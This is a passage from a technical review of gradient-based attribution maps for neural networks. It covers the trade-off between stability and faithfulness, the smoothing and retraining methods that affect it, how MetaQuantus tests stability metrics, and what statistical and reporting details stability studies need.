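The turning point should depend on the infidelity test. The per-unit test on MNIST replaces the entire image, so maps that describe the model over a wide area score better. For vanishingly small perturbations, the gradient is already optimal and the best smoothing radius is zero. Plotting the curve for several perturbation sizes would show how much smoothing suits each use.

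Yeh and colleagues also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They made images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people then used attribution maps to guess which half each model relied on. Every person saw each method's map for both models, which gives 32 answers per method:

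| Method | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map with the lowest possible infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

SmoothGrad reduced the gradient's infidelity by almost a third, but the number of correct answers rose only from 15 to 16, no better than guessing. The optimal map helped a great deal, but Yeh and colleagues calculated it by removing the left or right half of the image, so it directly measured what the participants had to guess.

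### Faithful to which model?

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness exists for any model, and prove it for SmoothGrad. They also prove that a model's robustness determines that of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations without further changes. For other models, they recommend composing the model with a kernel, which smooths it and makes its explanations strictly more robust, but they warn that this may make the explanations less faithful. They report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures.

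Yeh and colleagues show that smoothing can improve both robustness and faithfulness, which is consistent with this paper's finding that greater robustness can come at the expense of faithfulness. The MNIST curve contains both cases.

Smoothing a gradient is the same as taking the gradient of a smoothed model, because the order of differentiation and averaging doesn't matter:

$$\int \nabla f(x+z)\,k(z)\,dz = \nabla\!\int f(x+z)\,k(z)\,dz$$

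With enough copies, SmoothGrad is therefore the exact gradient of a slightly different model. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes this second model as a surrogate that lacks the original's high-frequency components, the parts of its output that fluctuate over short distances. The paper attributes the grainy look of ReLU gradients to the network's reliance on these components. If so, some of the grain that SmoothGrad removes reflects how the network works.

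The surrogate can resemble the original in its output but not in its gradient. For example, smoothing $f(x) = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with uniform noise between −0.2 and 0.2 changes the output by at most 0.05, but just below zero it raises the slope from 1 to almost 1.5.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, find a trade-off between stability and faithfulness by measuring faithfulness as the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps. By this definition the unsmoothed map is perfectly faithful, and smoothing can only reduce faithfulness, even if the smoothed map predicts the model's responses better. They acknowledge that fidelity here means fidelity to the original map.

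They also measure stability across changes in the training data or the random choices during training, rather than across changes in the input. They derive an upper limit on this instability that falls as the noise standard deviation $\sigma$ rises, and an upper limit on the fidelity error of $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of input features and $\Lambda$ depends on the network's weights. The error doesn't necessarily rise with its upper limit. For a linear model, smoothing leaves the gradient unchanged, so the error is zero at any $\sigma$. But their experiments on image datasets do show a trade-off, as smoothed maps vary less between training runs and differ more from the original gradient.

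Ye and Farnia suggest choosing according to the purpose. Someone debugging a misclassification wants to know what this particular network did, including its quirks. A researcher looking for signs of disease in retinal images wants patterns that would reappear in a network trained on other patients, and may prefer the smoothed map.

### SmoothGrad's low fidelity score

*Rethinking Robustness* seems to provide the most direct evidence of a trade-off between robustness and fidelity. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input were less robust than SmoothGrad but had higher fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether this points to a general trade-off.

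To measure fidelity, they repeatedly choose a random subset of features, add up its attribution scores, and record how far the predicted class's logit drops when baseline values replace those features. The fidelity score is the correlation between these sums and the drops. Each subset contains 392 of the 784 pixels for MNIST, 512 features for CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for the chest X-rays. The baseline is a black image for MNIST and the average test image for the other two datasets.

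This test favours methods that multiply by the input. Suppose a linear model has weights of equal size and random sign, and its input is a digit image with a fifth of the pixels white and the rest black. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, but the gradient still gives that pixel a score. For random subsets of half the pixels, the correlation is $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ for the gradient and 1 for the gradient multiplied by the input. Yet both maps describe the model exactly, and the gradient is perfectly stable.

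Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input and SmoothGrad usually doesn't, so the fidelity gap may have little to do with smoothing. A fairer test would compare the gradient with SmoothGrad, first without multiplying either by the input and then after multiplying both. Yeh and colleagues made comparisons of this kind, and smoothing lowered infidelity in most of them.

Making the faithfulness test itself tolerate noise can also change whether stabilising an explanation appears to make it less faithful. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) introduces MeTFA, a method for stabilising attribution maps. MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanation methods on standard metrics but raised it significantly on the paper's own robust versions of those metrics. The paper suggests that the original maps may score well by overfitting to artefacts, much as a model can be accurate on clean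 images but fail on noisy ones. That is plausible, but a metric that penalises sensitivity to noise will favour stabilised maps, so the small loss on the standard metrics is a better estimate of how much faithfulness stabilisation sacrifices.

### Combining methods

Averaging can also run across attribution methods instead of noisy copies. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* chooses the weights of such an average to improve either robustness or faithfulness. If the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1, the combined map $\Phi_w = \sum_i w_i\Phi_i$ satisfies

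$$\mathrm{MaxSens}(\Phi_w) \le \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{MaxSens}(\Phi_i), \qquad \mathrm{Infidelity}(\Phi_w) \le \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Infidelity}(\Phi_i)$$

Both inequalities hold because the errors and changes of different maps can cancel but never exceed their weighted total. In the example with alternating gradients, the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have an infidelity of 4 for steps of size 4, while their average has an infidelity of about 0.

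Since the optimiser could put all the weight on one method, the best combination is never worse than the best single method on the score it optimises. The other score has no such protection. The most stable combination of a constant map and Integrated Gradients is the constant map alone. To avoid this, one could minimise infidelity subject to a limit on max-sensitivity. (The inequalities are for unscaled maps, and scaling the combined map to unit norm can break the one for max-sensitivity.)

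### Retraining the model

Retraining a model can make its explanations more stable without any smoothing, but the new explanations describe a new model. A bank that must explain why its old model rejected an applicant can't explain a retrained model instead. If the model isn't yet in use, retraining it may be the better option.

Lower curvature can make a gradient explanation both more stable and more faithful. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$, its max-sensitivity for a budget $r$ is at most $Lr$, and its infidelity for perturbations of length $s$ is at most $L^2s^4/4$. Halving $L$ therefore halves the first bound and divides the second by four.

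Yeh and colleagues argue that adversarial training lowers curvature. They show that the loss on attacked inputs is at most the ordinary loss plus penalties for large gradients and high curvature. But training can lower the loss on attacked inputs without lowering this upper bound, so the inequality doesn't prove that training reduces the penalties.

Their MNIST results are consistent with the argument. On the adversarially trained network, infidelity is lower for every method:

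| Method | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.42 | 0.36 | 6.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.78 | 0.21 | 8.5 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 0.14 | 8.6 |
| Square | 0.46 | 0.06 | 7.7 |

The similar ratios suggest that much of the improvement may come from the new network's output changing less when patches are removed. Infidelity is a squared error on the scale of the model's output, so if those changes were 2.8 times smaller, every infidelity score would fall about eightfold, even if the maps were no better at predicting which patches matter. Dividing infidelity by the mean squared change in output would distinguish better maps from smaller output changes.

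Adversarial training doesn't always improve stability, either. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) attacked the maps of networks trained on three tabular datasets and measured top-8 overlap for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Adversarial training didn't raise the overlap in any of the nine combinations of dataset and method, and on Adult it lowered the gradient's overlap from 88 to 68 per cent. The three variants of the paper's own method, R2ET, which trains a network to keep its top features in place, raised the overlap in five, seven and eight of the nine combinations. But all three lowered it for Integrated Gradients on Adult, from 72 per cent to between 54 and 57, so training that stabilises the maps of one attribution method can make those of another less stable.

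Making a model's predictions more robust can also make its explanations less faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studied training that uses explanations to discourage image models from relying on shortcuts, such as a background that happens to go with a class. One training objective, Sufficiency, could make a model less vulnerable to changes in the shortcut and more reliant on the foreground, but lower the fidelity of its explanations. Two others, Invariance and Alignment, could raise the fidelity of gradient-based explanations, though not consistently. The paper measured the robustness of predictions rather than the stability of explanation maps, so it doesn't directly test whether more stable explanations are less faithful. It does show that anyone who retrains a model for robustness needs to measure the faithfulness of the new explanations separately.

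## How can a stability metric itself be tested?

Nobody knows how much a deep network's attribution map should change when the input changes slightly, so there is no true value to check a stability score against. Researchers can still run the metric on simple cases where they can work out the correct score, check that it reacts to large disruptions but not to trivial ones, and repeat the measurement to see how much the score varies.

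### Cases with a known answer

The easiest test uses a linear model, whose gradient is the same at every input. Any distance-based metric should therefore give the plain gradient a score of exactly 0. A higher score points to a mistake in the code. For example, when a perturbation changes the predicted class, the code may explain the new class instead of the original one. In a linear classifier with several classes, each class has its own weights, so the map then changes even though no class's gradient has changed.

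A score of 0 doesn't show that the metric can detect a change when there is one. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a test with a non-zero answer. For example, a linear model of a 784-pixel image could have one weight of 10 and 783 weights of 1. Changing only the heavily weighted pixel moves the map by ten times the size of the change, so the local Lipschitz constant is 10. For an l-infinity budget of 0.1, the true max-sensitivity of the unscaled map is 2.97. With 50 uniformly random neighbours, the typical estimates are about 1.2 for the Lipschitz constant and 1.9 for max-sensitivity. The sampled maximum is always a lower bound, and here it falls short by 88 per cent for the Lipschitz constant and 36 per cent for max-sensitivity.

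Random maps test the opposite extreme. Unrelated unit-norm maps are about 1.41 apart, whatever the perturbation radius. A sampled Lipschitz constant divides this distance by the length of the noise, so on MNIST its value for random maps is about 0.9 at a radius of 0.1 and about 87 at a radius of 0.001. A published constant of 0.9 could therefore mean that the map changed completely or that it barely changed, depending on the radius. Running the random control at the same radius would show which is true. The control has to draw a new map every time, because resetting the random seed before each draw produces the same map and makes random scores look perfectly stable.

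Stassin and colleagues included random maps and a Sobel edge detector among their dummy methods. A Sobel detector compares the brightness on either side of each pixel and does not use the model. They expected random maps to rank poorly for stability, and they expected the same of the edge detector because noise creates new edges.

The expected result for the edge detector depends on the image, so a low rank for it is not reliable evidence that a metric works. At a sharp vertical boundary between black and white, the standard Sobel filter gives a response of 4. Uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 adds a random response with a standard deviation of 0.2. This is small at the sharp boundary, but it is as large as the response at a faint edge with 5 per cent contrast, and in flat areas the noise produces the only response. A drawing with bold outlines could therefore have a high cosine similarity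 but a low Spearman correlation over all pixels.

A better test is to swap the network and keep the images and noise the same. Since the edge detector never uses the network, its stability score must stay exactly the same, provided that the test doesn't discard neighbours based on their predicted label. Adebayo and colleagues found that edge maps closely resemble the maps of some attribution methods, especially Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Reporting the edge detector's score beside a method's own would show how much stability is possible without explaining the model.

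### How MetaQuantus works

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, propose a test that needs no known answer. Their software, MetaQuantus, checks whether a metric stays steady under minor noise and reacts to severe disruption:

1. Calculate the metric for a set of inputs and several attribution methods.
2. Make a minor change that leaves the predicted class the same. The input test adds uniform noise, for example between −0.001 and 0.001. The model test multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1.
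3. Make a disruptive change that alters the predicted class, for example with noise between 0 and 1, or with much more variable multipliers for the weights.
4. Recalculate the metric after each change, and repeat with fresh noise. The main experiments used five repeats.
5. Compare the scores from before and after in the four ways below, and average the results into one number between 0 and 1.

The first two comparisons use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives a low p-value when one set of paired scores is consistently higher than the other. The table shows the four results for two deliberately useless metrics, one that always returns the same scores and one that returns random scores. The last two columns are for MNIST and probably come from the input test.

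| Comparison | Same scores | Random scores | Max-sensitivity | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor change: average p-value | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Disruptive change: 1 minus average p-value | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Minor change: share of methods that keep their rank | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Disruptive change: share of scores that get worse | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
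| Average | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

Max-sensitivity does barely better than a metric that always gives the same score. Its scores change a lot under disruption, but 99 per cent of them fail to get worse. This may be because Hedström and colleagues divide the change in the map by the norm of the input. Adding noise between 0 and 1 to a mostly black digit roughly doubles that norm, which halves the score for the same change in the map. The Lipschitz constant doesn't have this problem because it divides by the size of the perturbation instead. Repeating the test without the division would check this explanation. If it is right, the poor result applies to this way of scaling max-sensitivity.

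Averaged over the input and model tests, the results for the two stability metrics were:

| Dataset | Max-sensitivity | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.649 ± 0.007 | 0.741 ± 0.030 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.639 ± 0.036 | 0.710 ± 0.022 |
| Digits on photographic backgrounds | 0.637 ± 0.030 | 0.697 ± 0.020 |
| ImageNet | 0.610 ± 0.065 | 0.615 ± 0.071 |

Hedström and colleagues compared five kinds of metric and found that stability and randomisation metrics scored highest overall. They suggest that these metrics do well because their definitions already involve random changes.

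### What the MetaQuantus scores can't tell us

An ideal metric that relies on sampling would score about 0.5 on the first comparison and 0.875 overall, because if minor noise has no effect beyond the metric's own sampling noise, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Both stability metrics score between 0.36 and 0.58 on that comparison across all the datasets, which is roughly what unaffected metrics would score. The p-value also depends on the number of inputs, because a larger sample can detect a smaller shift. Testing more images could therefore make a metric look less resilient even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

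The ranking comparison has a similar problem. On MNIST, adding noise of 0.001 changed about a fifth of the methods' ranks for max-sensitivity and a quarter for the Lipschitz constant. But both metrics used only 10 random neighbours per image, so some ranks would probably have changed without the noise. Rerunning each metric on the unchanged inputs would show how many ranks change from sampling alone.

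MetaQuantus can also penalise a metric for a correct answer. For the plain gradient of a linear model, a correct metric returns 0 before and after any change to the input or the weights. It gets full marks for staying the same under minor noise and none for changing under disruption, so its overall score is 0.5, the same as for a metric whose output never changes. Disruption should make a stability score worse only if it makes the explanations less stable, which it may not do. Hedström and colleagues accept that scores won't always get worse in practice, and warn that a reliable metric need not measure what its name suggests. MetaQuantus is better suited to finding faults, such as the odd behaviour of max-sensitivity, than to choosing between two metrics with similar scores.

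### Would the ranking survive a second run?

On ImageNet, Hedström and colleagues rank the Lipschitz constant above the other stability metric, max-sensitivity, by 0.615 to 0.610. If the ± figures are standard deviations over their three independent runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about −0.15 to +0.16, so another three runs could easily reverse the order.

Testing every attribution method on the same images and perturbations requires no extra computation and can show which method is more stable when separate samples cannot. Suppose methods A and B have average max-sensitivities of 0.60 and 0.55 over 50 images each, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 between images. If the study used different images for each method, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is 0.05 ± 0.10, so either method could be more stable. If both methods explained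 the same images, the study can calculate the difference for each image. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the interval shrinks to 0.05 ± 0.03, and B is more stable.

Large gaps between methods' scores need less statistical care than small ones. In the main ImageNet comparison by Myana and colleagues, each result is a single average over 100 images. ERIG's max-sensitivity on the ResNet-101 is over 100 times lower than the next method's, and no plausible sampling error would reverse that order. Sampling error might reverse the order of Guided Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, whose relative input stability scores are 88 and 102. The appendix usefully plots the spread between images, but readers need a confidence interval for the difference to judge whether the order would hold.

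A sampled maximum can be inaccurate even when its interval is narrow, because every run may miss the worst neighbour. A simple but inconclusive test is to double the number of neighbours and check whether the ranking changes.

### What a test costs

The million forward and backward passes that Myana and colleagues count for 100 images, 50 perturbations each and 200 integration steps leave out the maps of the original images, which add another 20,000. How the cost grows for other methods follows from the running times that Sarpong and Commey list:

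| Attribution method | Assumed setting | Passes for 5,000 perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | None | 5,000 |
| SmoothGrad | 50 noisy copies | 250,000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 200 steps | 1 million |
| LIME | 1,000 samples | 5 million (forward only) |
| Expected Gradients | 200 steps, 10 baselines | 10 million |

On hardware that handles 500 passes a second, the Integrated Gradients test takes about 33 minutes. Repeating it with five random seeds on six networks takes 17 hours, and Expected Gradients would need a week. MetaQuantus multiplies the computing time further because it recalculates the metric 20 times, with five repeats each of minor and disruptive changes to the inputs and to the weights.

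How a study spends its budget therefore matters. For average sensitivity, extra images usually help more than extra neighbours. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 between images, and with the same standard deviation between the neighbours of one image. For $n$ images with $m$ neighbours each, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2 + 0.2^2/m}{n}}$$

This gives 0.020 for 100 images with 50 neighbours each and 0.009 for 500 images with 10 each, with almost the same amount of computation. The benefit of using more images and fewer neighbours doesn't extend to max-sensitivity, because using fewer neighbours lowers the expected maximum itself.

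### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution methods. It covers:

- the model and the exact output that the map explains
- what counts as a feature, and any normalisation, removal of signs or smoothing
- the baseline, the meaning of an absent feature, and the path or sampling scheme
- the mathematical properties that the method satisfies
- the number of samples, random seeds and variance estimates
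- at least one randomisation test, one faithfulness metric and one stability metric
- known weaknesses that apply to the case at hand

The checklist is a proposal rather than an agreed standard. It would prevent many of the ambiguities in published stability scores, but its own worked examples show that it needs more detail on how to report stability. In the example for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50, the stability entry is a max-sensitivity of 0.18 at a radius of 0.02, with no norm and no number of neighbours. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an l-infinity radius of 0.02 allows changes up to 388 times as long as an l2 radius of 0.02 does. If the maps have unit norm, 0.18 means a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the score has no clear meaning unless the scale of the maps is reported. The other example, which explains a credit-risk model, gives an infidelity score but no stability metric,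 although the checklist requires one.

A stability claim that others can check needs the following details as well. The entries in the second column are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| How the study chose neighbours | Uniform noise, l-infinity radius 0.02, pixels scaled from 0 to 1 |
| Treatment of changed predictions | Discarded 3% of neighbours because the label changed |
| Maps and distance | Signed maps, unit l2 norm, l2 distance |
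| Summary | Largest change per image, then the mean over images |
| Sample | 200 images, 50 neighbours each, 5 seeds, same noise for all methods |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the difference between methods |
| Controls | Scores for a random map and for a rerun on the unperturbed input |
| Software | Library version and every setting, including defaults |

Sarpong and Commey recommend Quantus for calculating the metrics, but naming the library isn't enough because its settings change what max-sensitivity means. Publishing the score for every image and method would help most. These scores take up far less space than the maps, and readers could use them to calculate their own intervals, replace means with medians and check whether a few images determined the ranking, without another million passes through the network.
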